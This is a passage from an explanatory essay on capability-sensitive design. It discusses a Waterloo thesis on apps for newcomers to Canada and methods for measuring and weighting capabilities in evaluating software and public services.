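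Cenci and Cawthorne held no workshops, and they say their approach still needs testing. Until somebody compares the two methods on a real project, it seems best to use Nussbaum's list to decide what a workshop must discuss, and to let the participants decide how to rank the items and whether to build anything. In Masisea, the team would have to ask patients and boat operators whether they wanted a drone before discussing requirements such as its speed.

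## A trial of the whole process: an app for newcomers to Canada

Few people have tried Jacobs's method on a real project. *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies* (Maocheia-Ricci and Law, 2026) mentions one attempt from 2024, in which van der Veen and colleagues used it to plan how to turn farm residues into products such as biofuels. The fullest use on working software comes from the University of Waterloo in Ontario. *Using a Capability Sensitive Design Approach to Support Newcomers Well-being*, a doctoral thesis (Bin Hannan, 2025), describes how a team interviewed immigrants and refugees, designed software with them and tried out two apps for eight weeks each.

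On average, immigrants arrive in Canada healthier than people born there, but their health gets worse the longer they stay. The team suspected that newcomers often can't use the help that exists. A free medical check-up, for example, does little for someone who has no transport or childcare, or who doesn't understand the health system.

### What newcomers and staff ranked highest

The team interviewed 50 adults from 18 countries who had moved to Canada within the past five years. It looked for them at food banks, places of worship, libraries and clinics, and held the interviews in nine languages with interpreters. Even so, 41 of the 50 had at least a bachelor's degree, so the results may not hold for people with little schooling.

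Each newcomer received ten cards based on Nussbaum's list and ranked the five capabilities that mattered most to them. They then marked whether moving to Canada had made each one better or worse. The team also interviewed 16 staff from 13 organisations that support newcomers and asked them to rank the five capabilities their organisation promoted.

The team combined the rankings with PyFLAGR, a software library that produced one weighted score per capability. The two groups differ in size, so only the ranks can be compared between them.

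| Capability card | Newcomers' rank | Staff's rank | Newcomers' score | Staff's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive care and support | 1 | 2 | 38.80 | 12.00 |
| Feel safe | 2 | 1 | 34.95 | 13.83 |
| Have a healthy lifestyle | 3 | 3 | 25.10 | 10.50 |
| Have social connections | 4 | 5 | 24.95 | 8.39 |
| Be who I want to be | 5 | 6 | 21.50 | 8.33 |
| Enjoy culture | 6 | 4 | 20.30 | 8.67 |
| Have control over political and material environment | 7 | 8 | 17.85 | 5.28 |
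| Express feelings | 8 | 7 | 17.35 | 7.89 |
| Enjoy and protect nature | 9 | 10 | 16.50 | 0.00 |
| Play | 10 | 9 | 13.70 | 5.11 |

Which capability the newcomers ranked highest depends on how one counts. Forty per cent put feeling safe first, and only 12 per cent put care and support first. But care and support came out ahead under the team's scoring because 42 people had it among their five choices, against 37 for feeling safe. Bin Hannan names the library but not the scoring rule, so readers can't check how much a first place counted.

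Bin Hannan concludes that newcomers and organisations have similar priorities. The rankings are close, except for nature, which 14 newcomers chose but scored zero among staff. But the two groups answered different questions. An organisation may promote safety because its funders pay for it, and its staff might answer differently if asked what newcomers value.

Of the 37 newcomers who chose safety, 30 said it had improved since they moved, while 19 of the 32 who chose social connections said theirs had got worse. The thesis also lists care and support among the capabilities that declined, although by its own count 22 people reported an improvement and 20 a decline.

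Some of these changes are easier to understand from the interviews than from the counts. A refugee from Colombia lost her right to legal aid when she found a full-time job, and had less than a month to raise thousands of dollars for a lawyer. An older refugee from Pakistan said that officials arranged everything for refugees in their first year, including transport, but that refugees were on their own afterwards. A woman from Nigeria had medical training but no licence to practise in Canada, so when she met a mother with a sick child, she could only advise the mother to keep him hydrated.

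### Disadvantages that spread

The team also wanted to know which capabilities affect the others. It took its concepts from Wolff and de-Shalit's *Disadvantage* (2007), which revises the theories of Sen and Nussbaum. A corrosive disadvantage causes further disadvantages. Physical violence, for example, harms a person's health and may also make them afraid to go out. A fertile functioning tends to secure other functionings. *Envisioning Communities* (2021), which asks people planning AI projects to look for fertile capabilities, gives the example of reading, which can help someone work, associate with others and control their environment. Joel can manage his benefits claim if the office lets him speak his answers. Learning to read will take him longer, but it will also let him manage much else.

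Wolff and de-Shalit developed these ideas for governments that want to reduce inequality. The Fairness Foundation's summary of their book explains that disadvantages tend to cluster, so that the same people do badly in several respects. A government can then identify the worst-off without deciding how much health counts relative to housing, and can break up the clusters by concentrating on the disadvantages that cause others. Wolff and de-Shalit also hold that people need to be able to sustain a functioning over time, and to be free from constant worry about losing it. The refugee who lost her legal aid lacked that security even while she still had the aid. Wolff and de-Shalit report in *On Fertile Functionings* that Nussbaum accepts this idea with qualifications, under the name "capability security".

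To map these effects, two members of the Waterloo team went through every quotation that mentioned two or more capabilities and recorded whether one had helped or harmed another. They often disagreed at first, scoring 0.46 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After several meetings they coded the quotations again and reached 0.74. They then drew arrows between the capabilities and weighted each arrow by how often people had mentioned that effect.

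Three corrosive disadvantages stood out: lacking control over one's political and material environment, lacking social connections, and being unable to express one's feelings. The first includes problems with work and housing. A student from Mexico told the team, "in my budget, I can pick, home or eat". Others had taken jobs unrelated to their training, which damaged their sense of who they were. Social connections were the most fertile capability, since friends, relatives and neighbours had helped people find doctors, flats and jobs.

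Newcomers ranked control over their environment only seventh, so a team that designed for the top-ranked capabilities might have neglected work and housing. This is a good reason to ask how capabilities affect one another as well as which ones people value most.

The map is weak evidence about causes, though. Each arrow shows how often people mentioned an effect, which may differ from how strong or common the effect is. The interviewers also asked newcomers directly how much they had relied on friends and organisations from their own cultural group. That question encourages stories about the benefits of social connections, and the script had no similar question about nature, for example.

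### Ten cards, then fourteen, then twelve

After the interviews, the team decided that some of the ten cards were still too abstract. It rewrote the set as 14 cards and used them in a co-design session with 22 newcomers and seven staff. In the first hour, newcomers and staff sat together at mixed tables, wrote newcomers' problems on sticky notes and sorted them under the cards. The two groups then sat at separate tables and passed round a piece of cardboard shaped like a tablet. They imagined that it could solve any of the problems and wrote down what it would do.

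The session led the team to change Jacobs's capability hierarchy, in which each capability has its own norms and requirements. In the new version, several capabilities can share a norm, and one requirement can serve them all. For example, a newcomer might use translation to describe symptoms to a doctor, talk to a neighbour or take part in a religious service.

By the time the team built its main app, the list had changed again.

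| Length of list | Where the team used it | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Interviews | 50 newcomers, 16 staff |
| 14 | Co-design session | 22 newcomers, 7 staff |
| 14 | Journal app | 18 international students |
| 12 | Newcomer App | 32 newcomers |

Bin Hannan explains that people don't understand a card that is too abstract, but one that is too concrete makes them think about tasks instead of what they are entitled to. The final list replaces much of "control over political and material environment" with "find meaningful work" and "manage basic needs (food, shelter)". It also adds "care for others" and "maintain home country connection". Political participation no longer has its own item, and the nearest is probably "communicate thoughts and ideas".

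These changes probably made the software easier to use, but the studies can't show progress from one to the next because of them. Nobody can tell whether newcomers' control over their environment improved between the interviews and the field study, because the later list has no such item. Splitting an item can also change a ranking. Someone who once ranked control over their environment second might now rank work second and leave out food and shelter, although they care about all of these as much as before.

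The team could have avoided part of this problem by using Nussbaum's ten capabilities as fixed headings and changing only the wording beneath them. "Find meaningful work" and "manage basic needs" would then both have gone under control over one's environment, and the lack of a political item would have been obvious.

### The journal app and the well-being scores

Before building the main app, the team tested whether people would benefit from planning their activities around capabilities. They asked users of the Life Transition Journal to choose at least two of the 14 capabilities each week, plan an action for each, and record afterwards whether it had helped. The team recruited 20 first-year international students who were about to spend their first winter in Canada, and 18 stayed in the study, which ran from January to March 2024.

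The stories are encouraging. A student who called himself an introvert stopped waiting for his friends to organise things and arranged a get-together himself. Another, from Iran, grew sabzeh, the sprouted lentils his family always had at the Iranian new year, and video-called his parents. But an app could do little about some of the plans. One student decided to buy a monitor and then found he couldn't afford one.

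The students filled in the Short Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Well-Being Scale before and after the eight weeks. It has seven items, such as how often the person has felt relaxed, useful or close to other people. Scores rose for 15 of the 18 students. A paired t-test, which compares each person's two scores, gave t = 3.70 and p = 0.0018, so a difference this large would occur fewer than two times in a thousand if the true average change were zero. Based on the t value, the average gain was about 0.87 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, so the improvement was fairly consistent.

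The test result makes chance an unlikely explanation for the rise, but it doesn't show that the journal caused it. The students had been in Canada for four months at most when they joined the study, and many people feel better as they make friends and learn their way around. The study also began in midwinter and ended near spring. Without a control group of similar students who didn't use the journal, the study can't separate these effects from the app's.

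Payment is another problem. The team paid participants in proportion to their active weeks, and a week counted as active only if the student had chosen capabilities and completed at least one action. So the number of completed actions partly reflects what the students were paid to do.

Even if the app caused a gain, it would be a gain in how the students felt. One item, on being able to make up one's own mind, comes close to measuring a capability. Scores on the others could improve because a student had more opportunities or had come to expect less.

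### The Newcomer App in use

The main app, the Newcomer App, works in 14 languages. Users can search for organisations, events and articles in 18 categories, such as housing and recreation. They can also choose one of the 12 capabilities and make their own plan or use one the app suggests. An "Ask" screen offers a chatbot and live translation between two people.

Forty-two newcomers from 12 countries attended a training session and had the app for eight weeks in early 2025. The analysis covers the 32 who completed the final survey and interview. If the other ten dropped out because the app hadn't helped them, the results overstate how much it helped.

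Those 32 people made and completed 443 plans, and said that 311 of the plans (70 per cent) had helped the capability they were meant for. Twenty people said the app's suggestions had enabled them to make concrete plans. Few found the chatbot useful, and one called it a last resort.

Completed plans can differ in how much they expand a person's capabilities. One woman had heard of the local farmers' market but went only after the app suggested it, and now goes regularly. The market had been open to her all along, so the app changed what she did without giving her a new option. Another woman learned about a nearby Korean restaurant from the app. In terms of Kleine's Choice Framework, the restaurant already existed and the app made her aware of it, which is a real but modest gain. If someone had found a job through the app that they could not otherwise have got, the gain would have been much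 larger. The log would record all three simply as completed plans.

The team had a better instrument in the paper notebooks it gave every participant. Each week, participants were to write down up to three capabilities that had improved or declined, and why. These entries would still have been self-reports, but about people's lives rather than their use of the app. The thesis gives no totals from the notebooks.

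Bin Hannan also used logistic regression to test whether people who browsed a category were more likely to make a plan for a related capability. The strongest link was between employment pages and plans to find meaningful work, with an odds ratio of 9.03. For example, if a quarter of the people who never opened the employment pages had made such a plan, about three-quarters of those who opened them would have. The next strongest link was between recreation pages and plans to play and explore, at 7.77. People who browsed government pages were less likely to plan for communicating their thoughts and ideas, with an odds ratio of 0.32.

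There are several reasons not to rely on these figures. Someone who needs a job will probably look at job pages and also plan to find work, even if the pages don't influence the plan. The results show only the strongest category for each capability, out of 216 possible pairs. If the team tested them all and no real links existed, about 11 would pass the usual test of significance by chance. With only 32 people, the estimates would be unstable anyway. The thesis also gives conflicting p-values. For employment, the table has 0.001 and the text has 0.03. For the government pages, the table has 0.048, which is just significant, but the text has 0.07 and describes the link as not significant. Bin Hannan nevertheless treats this link as a sign that newcomers struggle to make themselves heard by the authorities. That may well be true, but the interviews are much better evidence for it.

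The search logs also conflict with the interviews. Play came last in the newcomers' ranking, and only six of the 50 chose it, but "play and explore" attracted by far the most searches in the app. The interviews and the app involved different people and different wording, which may explain part of the gap. Festivals are also much easier to search for than safety. A team that used searches to measure what people value would conclude that newcomers care more about recreation than safety.

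In a fairer test, half the participants would get the same directory, in the same languages, without the capabilities or the planner. Both groups would have the same information about jobs and doctors, so a difference in what they could later do would be evidence for designing around capabilities.

### From one project to a workflow

The Waterloo researchers have since turned their experience into a general procedure called CSD-Cascade. They introduced it in *Accounting for (Dis)Advantages in Capability Sensitive Design for Marginalized Communities*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. Maocheia-Ricci and Law describe a process in which the team first identifies a community and rewords the capabilities to suit it. The team then uses cards in interviews and workshops to find out people's priorities, what they lack, which conversion factors matter, which disadvantages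 are corrosive, and which functionings are fertile. Next, it derives requirements through a hierarchy, tests a prototype in the field, and returns to an earlier step with what it has learned.

The main addition to Jacobs's method is the search for corrosive disadvantages and fertile functionings. This search gives a team with a limited budget a reason to start with one capability rather than another. The Newcomer App hasn't shown that this works, because it offered social connections as one of 12 choices. To find out, the team would have to compare people who started with social connections to people who started with another choice.

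Maocheia-Ricci and Law think the same workflow could serve other theories. Their example is the work of the philosopher Eva Kittay, who counts being cared for when dependent, and supported when caring for others, as a further primary good alongside Rawls's. They suggest that a design method based on Kittay's work would suit projects for older or physically disabled people better than projects for newcomers or refugees. Because the workflow accepts any list, a team still has to defend the one it chooses.

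Another round for the Newcomer App could begin with one participant's comment that its job listings were for professionals, while many newcomers first look for part-time or restaurant work. The team could easily add such listings. But the woman who couldn't treat the sick child needs a medical licence, which no new version of the app can give her, so the team would have to take that finding to the body that issues licences.

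## Measuring what people could do, when only what they do is visible

The Newcomer App's log recorded the 443 plans that people completed, but not the things they could have done and decided against, or the things they wanted to do and couldn't. Most data about people have this gap, because surveys and logs mostly record the options people take, and a capability also includes the options they don't.

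Sen's notation shows how much a single observation leaves open. Mara and Joel both rang their relatives and made no benefit claim, so an evaluator sees b = (1,0) for each of them. With two functionings there are four possible combinations, and eight different capability sets contain (1,0). Even if we assume that anyone can do neither thing, four sets remain:

- {(1,0), (0,0)}
- {(1,0), (0,0), (0,1)}
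- {(1,0), (0,0), (1,1)}
- {(1,0), (0,0), (0,1), (1,1)}

Joel has the first and Mara has the last. Watching them for longer might prove that Mara can make a claim, if she makes one next month, but it would never prove that Joel can't. Researchers can narrow down the possibilities in several ways, each of which substitutes an assumption for the missing observations.

### Using what people do as a proxy

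According to *Can capabilities be self-reported?* (Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues, 2013), most attempts to measure capabilities have measured functionings instead. This assumes that people who can do something will do it. The proxy is much more reliable when people do something than when they don't. Someone who has claimed a benefit without help was able to, at least that time, but someone who hasn't claimed may or may not be able to.

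The assumption is reasonable when nearly everyone with the option would take it. Few people who can easily claim money they are entitled to will go without it, so the share of entitled people who receive their benefits is a fair measure of whether they can get them. The assumption is also reasonable for comparing groups whose wishes are probably similar. If deaf people complete claims half as often as hearing people with the same entitlements, the gap is unlikely to be because they want the money less. The proxy is poor for things that many people don't want to do, such as appealing against a decision or joining a large group on a messaging app.

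Some philosophers think functionings matter in their own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Phillips, who argues for equality of outcomes rather than opportunities. Those who think people should bear the results of their own choices need to know what options each person had, because they think someone who turned down a good option has less of a claim on others than someone who never had it.

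Members of the public may also care more about the functioning itself in some parts of life than in others. Lorgelly, Lorimer and colleagues (2015), in *Operationalising the Capability Approach as an Outcome Measure in Public Health*, asked 18 people in Glasgow whether they valued being able to do something more than doing it. Sixteen preferred being able to express their views to expressing them. For the love, care and support of family and friends, seven preferred enjoying it to being able to, and one wasn't sure. The sample is too small to settle anything, but the answers suggest that an evaluator of an app for lonely people should measure whether users have company, as well as whether they could have it.

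### Recording the alternatives a person had

Another answer is to record refined functionings, as in Sen's example of fasting. In a benefits office, "claimed through the app while the counter was open" and "claimed through the app after the counter closed" would be different refined functionings, but the log would record both as a claim through the app. A rise in the share of claims made through the app might therefore mean that people prefer it, or only that they have lost the alternative.

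A survey can find out whether people could do something they don't do by asking them why they don't. *The Development of Capability Indicators* (Anand, Hunter and colleagues, 2009) uses a questionnaire of more than 60 items, known as OCAP, which roughly 1,000 British adults answered in 2005. Respondents said whether they normally met friends or family for a drink or a meal at least once a month and, if not, why not. Someone who can't afford to go out and someone who would rather stay at home have the same functioning, but they give different reasons. The questionnaire includes the same follow-up for taking a week's holiday and for eating fresh meat, chicken or fish twice a week.

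An evaluator could easily adapt the follow-up by asking whether people used the benefits app to report a change in their income and, if not, whether they had nothing to report, didn't know they could, tried and failed, or were afraid of losing money. But this method misses people who used the app because they had no choice, unless the evaluator also asks what else they could have done. It also depends on people knowing their own reasons, and Joel may sincerely say that he prefers his cousin to handle his claims.

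### Asking people what they can do

The most direct method is to ask people about their capabilities. ICECAP-A, a questionnaire for adults, does this with five questions. Its developers chose the topics by interviewing 36 members of the public about what mattered in their lives, then held 18 more interviews to find the right wording (Keeley, Al-Janabi and colleagues, 2015, *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*). Each question offers four answers, from full capability to none, and health economists attach a value to each answer to calculate a single score.

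OCAP-18 is a shorter version of the OCAP questionnaire. Lorgelly and her co-workers used focus groups, interviews and factor analysis to cut 64 items to 43 and then to 18, with at least one for each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities.

| Questionnaire | What it covers | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| ICECAP-A | Stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement, enjoyment | "I can have a lot of love, friendship and support" |
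| OCAP-18 | Nussbaum's ten capabilities, in 18 items | "I am able to influence decisions affecting my local area" |
| OCAP | Nussbaum's ten capabilities, in more than 60 items | "Are you prevented from moving home?" |

When Lorgelly's team shortened the questionnaire, they reworded some items to ask about capability. "I respect, value and appreciate people around me" became "I am able to respect, value and appreciate people around me". Other items still ask about functionings, such as how often the person has lost sleep over worry in the past four weeks. The team also dropped most of the "If not, why not?" questions, but kept one about why the person doesn't own a home. This made the questionnaire quicker to answer, but those questions were probably the best way to tell a choice from an obstacle.

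### Do people answer the question they are asked?

Al-Janabi, Keeley and their co-workers asked 34 British adults to think aloud while they filled in ICECAP-A. Four researchers then checked the transcripts for errors and signs of struggle. They found errors in six of the 170 answers and struggles in ten, a little over 9 per cent in total. The same people had trouble with 15 of 204 answers, or about 7 per cent, on EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire.

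Many respondents understood the distinction between capability and functioning without help. One person said they could be independent in many things but probably were in only a few, adding, "That is most probably my choice." Others had trouble with the word "can". One man wondered whether the question about love and friendship meant whether he was worthy of them, then answered according to how much he had.

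People also imagined different circumstances when they answered, which is a less obvious problem. Some thought about what they could do now, and others about their potential or aspirations, which would tend to produce higher answers. They also differed on whether to count family commitments as a limit on their independence. Al-Janabi and colleagues recommend telling people more clearly which time frame and constraints to consider.

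They also looked for signs that people had adapted to their situation. Older people tended to reinterpret "achievement" in terms of health, hobbies or family instead of work, but did not appear to lower their standards. Adaptation was more evident in answers to the health questionnaire. A 77-year-old man who had to sit down every half hour when he was out reported no problems with walking about, because he was comparing himself with other people his age. So adaptation did not affect answers about capability more than answers about health, although few people in the sample were in poor health.

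Al-Janabi (2017), in *Do capability and functioning differ?*, tested how often what people can do (capability) differs from what they actually do (functioning). He changed ICECAP-A to ask about both in each of its five areas, and analysed answers from 943 people in the UK, who were relatives of people who had had meningitis and so not a cross-section of the public. The two answers were the same in 86 per cent of the pairs. Capability was higher in 12 per cent, and functioning was higher in 2 per cent, which should be impossible. About a third of the people who answered every question reported at least one area in which they could do more than they did. This gap was most common for achievement, at 17 per cent, and least common for love and friendship, at 8 per cent.

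Despite the 86 per cent match, functionings can be a misleading proxy for capabilities, because the mismatches were not spread evenly. People with and without degrees reported very similar functionings, but those with degrees reported higher capabilities, a difference that a survey of functionings alone would have largely missed. Al-Janabi suggests that spending on education may look better if the aim is to improve capabilities, and spending on health if the aim is to improve functionings.

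Another explanation he mentions is that graduates may simply be better at noticing that the two questions are different. People in poor health also reported more gaps between what they could do and what they did, perhaps because they were thinking of what they could do if they were well. That would not be a capability in Sen's sense, because a capability has to be open to the person as things stand. The study included no question about reasons, so it can't distinguish people who chose to do less from people who were prevented from doing more.

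Other studies have checked whether scores vary as expected. Al-Janabi, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure*, interviewed 418 British adults. Scores differed between health and socio-economic groups as predicted, though not between more and less deprived areas, and they followed people's sense of freedom slightly more closely than measures of health and happiness did. Lorgelly and colleagues sent OCAP-18 to 1,000 addresses in Glasgow, got 180 replies and added 18 interviews. With all items weighted equally, the average score was 10.73 for people with household incomes below £10,000 a year and 13.94 for those above £40,000. The scores correlated with EQ-5D at 0.58.

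Correlations of this kind are the usual evidence for capability questionnaires, according to the review *Measuring capabilities in health and physical activity promotion*. They show that the answers are not random, but they are weaker evidence that the answers describe people's options, since a questionnaire that measured only functionings would probably also correlate with health and income. Asking people whether they can do something and then having them try would give better evidence.

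### Using the questionnaires to evaluate a product

Health researchers have used these questionnaires in trials of treatments. Keeley and colleagues studied how well ICECAP-A detected changes during a randomised trial for knee pain. The Open University's *The Capabilities Measurement Project* lists a version of OCAP called OxCAP-MH, which researchers used in an Oxford trial of community treatment for people with mental illness. The researchers adapting OCAP-18 for this trial found that four of its questions, including the one about life expectancy, were irrelevant, distressing or hard to interpret for these patients. They also added a question about access to activities and employment.

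Someone evaluating a health app or assistive technology could use the same questionnaires, but would probably have to adapt them too. ICECAP-A covers a person's whole life in five questions with four answers each. A talking pill box could let a blind man manage his own medicine, a large gain for him, but he might still tick "independent in many things" both before and after. An unchanged score would therefore not show that the device had failed.

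Narrower questions should make such changes easier to detect, and may also be easier to answer. Al-Janabi and his co-workers give the example of asking whether someone is able to walk to the shops. For the benefits app, the question could be, "If your income changed this week, could you report it yourself, using the phone you have now?" This specifies the time frame and the resources. An evaluator could also use ICECAP-A to look for effects elsewhere in people's lives. For example, the app might let people file claims but leave them feeling less secure.

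### Capability as a hidden variable

If people's answers are unreliable, an evaluator can try to work out their capabilities from several indicators at once. The economist Jaya Krishnakumar has developed models that treat a capability as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that nobody observes directly but that influences things people do observe. A simple version has two kinds of equation:

c = βx + u

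yₖ = λₖc + eₖ

Here c is the hidden capability, x is a cause of it, such as a person's reading level, and β measures how strongly x affects c. Each y is an indicator, and its λ, called a loading, measures how closely the indicator follows the capability. The terms u and e stand for everything else. In fuller versions, several capabilities can also influence one another.

Suppose c is the capability to manage one's own benefit claim, and there are three indicators: filing a claim without help, correcting a mistake on the form, and finding out the reason for a decision. Put c and the indicators on a standard scale, so that each has a variance of one. The correlation between two indicators is then the product of their loadings. If the correlations are 0.48 between the first and second, 0.40 between the first and third, and 0.30 between the second and third, then

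λ₁² = (0.48 × 0.40) / 0.30 = 0.64

so the first loading is 0.8. The other two come out at 0.6 and 0.5. Filing a claim without help is therefore the best single indicator of the three, and a model with all of them can give each person an estimated score.

The calculation assumes that the indicators are correlated only because they all depend on the capability. But they can also be correlated because of what people want. Someone with plenty of savings may not bother to claim, correct mistakes or ask for reasons. Like Joel, they would score low on all three, even though they could do all of them. The hidden variable would then mix what people can do with what they want to do. To separate the two, the evaluator needs other data, such as whether each person wanted to claim, and has to assume which variables affect people's options and which affect only their choices. The evaluator can't check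 those assumptions from the correlations alone.

Researchers can test such a method on simulated people, because they know what each simulated person could have done and can compare that with the estimate. Krishnakumar and Chávez-Juárez built a simulated society to evaluate estimators of capability in this way. A method that fails in the simulation is unlikely to work on real claimants, though one that succeeds could still fail if real people differ from the simulated ones.

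### When deprivation is a matter of degree

Someone who needs an hour to report a change of income is neither clearly able nor clearly unable to do it. The economist Enrica Chiappero-Martinetti has used fuzzy sets to measure well-being in cases like this. Unlike an ordinary set, a fuzzy set allows partial membership, so a person can belong to it to any degree between 0 and 1.

Suppose the evaluator decides that anyone who can report the change within 20 minutes is not deprived at all, and that anyone who needs 90 minutes or more is completely deprived. Between those points, for someone who needs t minutes,

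degree of deprivation = (t − 20) / (90 − 20)

A person who needs 55 minutes is deprived to degree 0.5, meaning that "deprived" only partly applies to them. This differs from a 50 per cent chance that they are deprived, because it can be true even when the evaluator knows everything about their situation.

The advantage of the fuzzy measure is that small differences in time have small effects on the result. A single cut-off at 55 minutes would put people who took 54 and 56 minutes in different categories, so a minor redesign that saved everyone two minutes might look like a large improvement for many people. The fuzzy measure would record a slight improvement for each of them.

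The two end points are still value judgements, and so is the choice of a straight line between them. A straight line would be wrong for some purposes. For example, someone who can complete only nine of a claim's ten compulsory steps gets no money, but a straight line would score them as only 10 per cent deprived.

Fuzzy sets also don't show which options people had but didn't take. Times from the app's log cover only people who reported a change, so they measure functioning. Times from a test in which everyone tries the task come closer to measuring capability.

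### Simulating the options

A simulation can explicitly represent the options people don't take, because they have to be programmed in. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (Aguilera, Osman and Curto, 2025) proposes an agent-based model, in which many simulated people act and interact, to compare homelessness policies in Barcelona. Each simulated person has resources and personal characteristics, and faces laws and social norms. The actions open to them represent their capabilities, and the actions they take represent their functionings.

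They illustrate the idea with two sick people, only one of whom is registered as a resident. The registered person can see a doctor, which leads to better health and a reward of +10, or go without, which leads to worse health and a reward of −10. This person chooses the doctor. The unregistered person would value seeing the doctor just as much, but the law makes that action impossible, so they go without and get sicker. If we added a registered person who stays away because they dislike doctors, they would do the same thing as the unregistered person but would have different possible actions in the model.

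An evaluator could model claimants this way before a benefits office closed its counter, to see which of them would have no way left to claim. However, the capabilities in the model are the programmer's assumptions, so running it can't reveal that Joel is unable to use the form. If someone has already established that, the model can help work out what follows for people like him under different rules. Aguilera and colleagues plan to use survey data from charities and to check the model with people who work in the field. Their paper is a proposal, and its example has no simulation results.

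### What usage logs and A/B tests measure

Software companies have far more data about behaviour than most poverty researchers, but nearly all of it concerns functionings. A feature may go unused because people don't want it, don't know about it or can't use it. Time spent in an app is no better a guide, since a slow reader may spend longer on a form than someone who finds it easy.

Suppose the benefits app gets a button for asking the office to review a refusal. An evaluator follows 100 people in each of two towns whose claims the office has refused. In both towns, ten people use the button, so the usage rate is 10 per cent. Their situations could still be very different:

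| | Northgate | Southgate |
|---|---|---|
| Used the button | 10 | 10 |
| Knew about it and could have used it, but didn't want a review | 75 | 10 |
| Didn't know about it, but could have used it once told | 10 | 30 |
| Couldn't have used it even if told | 5 | 50 |

In Northgate, 85 people knew about the button and could use it, compared with 20 in Southgate. An evaluator who thinks people can have an option they don't know about would also count those who only needed to be told about the button. It is safest to report that group separately.

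One extra question would reveal much of the difference: "If you had wanted a review, could you have asked for one in the app?" The evaluator could then show the button to everyone who hadn't used it and ask them to send a practice request on their own phone, without help. If the table is right, 85 of the 90 non-users in Northgate would succeed, but only 40 of the 90 in Southgate. The practice request would miss some obstacles, such as the fear that a review will make someone lose their existing benefits, so the evaluator should ask about that too.

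In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users one of two versions of its software and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, the test is a good way to find out whether a change in the software caused a change in behaviour. But if the company judges the versions by usage, it may pick the wrong one.

Suppose a reminder in Northgate raises use of the button from 10 to 20 per cent, entirely by persuading people who already knew about it, so nobody gains an option. In Southgate, a version that accepts spoken answers makes the button usable for all 50 people who had been blocked. Only five of them want a review this year, so use rises from 10 to 15 per cent. The reminder increases usage by twice as much as the spoken version, but only the spoken version increases capability.

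If usage rises after an obstacle is removed, that is still good evidence that the obstacle had been stopping somebody, but the lack of a rise is much weaker evidence that nobody gained. Logs can also contain better clues than the usage rate. For example, someone who starts a review request three times and never sends it probably wanted a review and couldn't get one, and is worth contacting.

The office could also keep the A/B test but change what it measures. It would give the spoken version to a random half of the people in Southgate, then ask everyone in both halves to send a practice request. The comparison of success rates would cover people who don't want a review this year but may need one later.

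## Where the weights come from

From the Southgate trial, the office would learn how many more people can ask for a review once the app accepts spoken answers. Suppose all 50 people who had been blocked now can, but the office pays for the new version by cutting the staff who explain refusals, and 25 people can no longer find out why their claims failed. More measurement won't settle whether this is an improvement. If the office adds up the gains and losses, it is an improvement only if being able to find out the reason counts for less than twice as much as being able to ask for a review.

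### What a weight asserts

A weight sets a rate of exchange between capabilities, as Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, explain. Take a score that is a weighted sum of two capabilities:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If w₁ is 0.25 and w₂ is 0.5, a gain of two units in the first capability makes up for a loss of one unit in the second.

The rate of exchange between two capabilities depends on their scales as well as their weights, although people often read weights as statements of importance. Suppose an evaluator compares several towns and rescales each capability so that the worst town gets 0 and the best gets 1. The share of people who can manage their own claims ranges from 20 to 80 per cent, and the share who can keep their income private from 50 to 60 per cent. One percentage point is then a sixtieth of the first scale and a tenth of the second. With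 equal weights, one percentage point of privacy counts as much as six of claiming, which probably nobody intended.

The rate can also change with how scarce a capability is. If 20 per cent can manage their claims and 80 per cent have privacy, and the evaluator multiplies the two shares instead of adding them, a small increase in the first share makes up for a decrease about four times as large in the second.

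The choice of weights can decide the result. Decancq and Lugo mention a 1987 study that ranked 329 American metropolitan areas by climate, health, security and economic performance. Changing only the weights could put any of 134 areas first and any of 150 last, including 59 that could come either first or last.

### Six ways to set the weights

Decancq and Lugo sort weighting methods by the information they use. Data-driven methods use only data on who has which capabilities, so they face David Hume's objection that no statement about what ought to be follows from facts alone. Normative methods use only value judgements, so someone must decide whose judgements to use. Hybrid methods combine data about people's lives with people's own valuations, and may have both problems.

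The table shows six methods applied to one benefits office, with invented findings. The three capabilities, always in this order, are managing one's own claim, keeping one's income private and finding out why the office refused a claim.

| Method | Class | Invented finding | Claim | Privacy | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Normative | There are three capabilities | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
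| Frequency | Data-driven | 80, 60 and 40 per cent of claimants have them | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Principal components | Data-driven | Claim and reason correlate at 0.4; privacy correlates with neither | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Expert budget | Normative | The experts settle on 40, 10 and 50 points | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Stated preferences | Hybrid | 90, 60 and 30 per cent of the public call them necessary | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
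| Life satisfaction | Hybrid | Having them goes with 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4 extra points of satisfaction | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Equal weights are the most common choice. Mayer and Jencks used them for ten kinds of hardship in 1989 because they had no reliable basis for anything else. But equal weighting isn't neutral, because it depends on how finely the team divides the list. If the team splits managing a claim into filing it and correcting it, claiming's share of the total weight rises from a third to half, although nobody has decided that it matters more.

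Frequency weighting, as Desai and Shah proposed it in 1988, gives each capability a weight proportional to the share of people who have it. The rationale is that people feel a lack more keenly when few others share it, so going without caviar for breakfast counts for very little. The drawback is that a deprivation counts for less as it becomes more common. If the office stopped explaining refusals to anybody, the weight on finding out the reason would fall to zero and the weight on claiming would rise from 0.44 to 0.57. Joel, who can't manage his claim, would then seem more seriously deprived, although nothing about his claim had changed. Dutta, Nogales and Yalonetzky (2023) study such effects in poverty indices under the name "measurement externalities".

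Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of indicators that accounts for the most variation between people. In the example, privacy gets no weight because it doesn't rise and fall with the other two indicators, but that could equally be a reason to keep it, since they contain no information about it. The World Bank economist Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, accepts the technique only where all the indicators measure the same underlying thing. It might therefore suit three indicators of one capability, such as managing a claim, but not three different capabilities.

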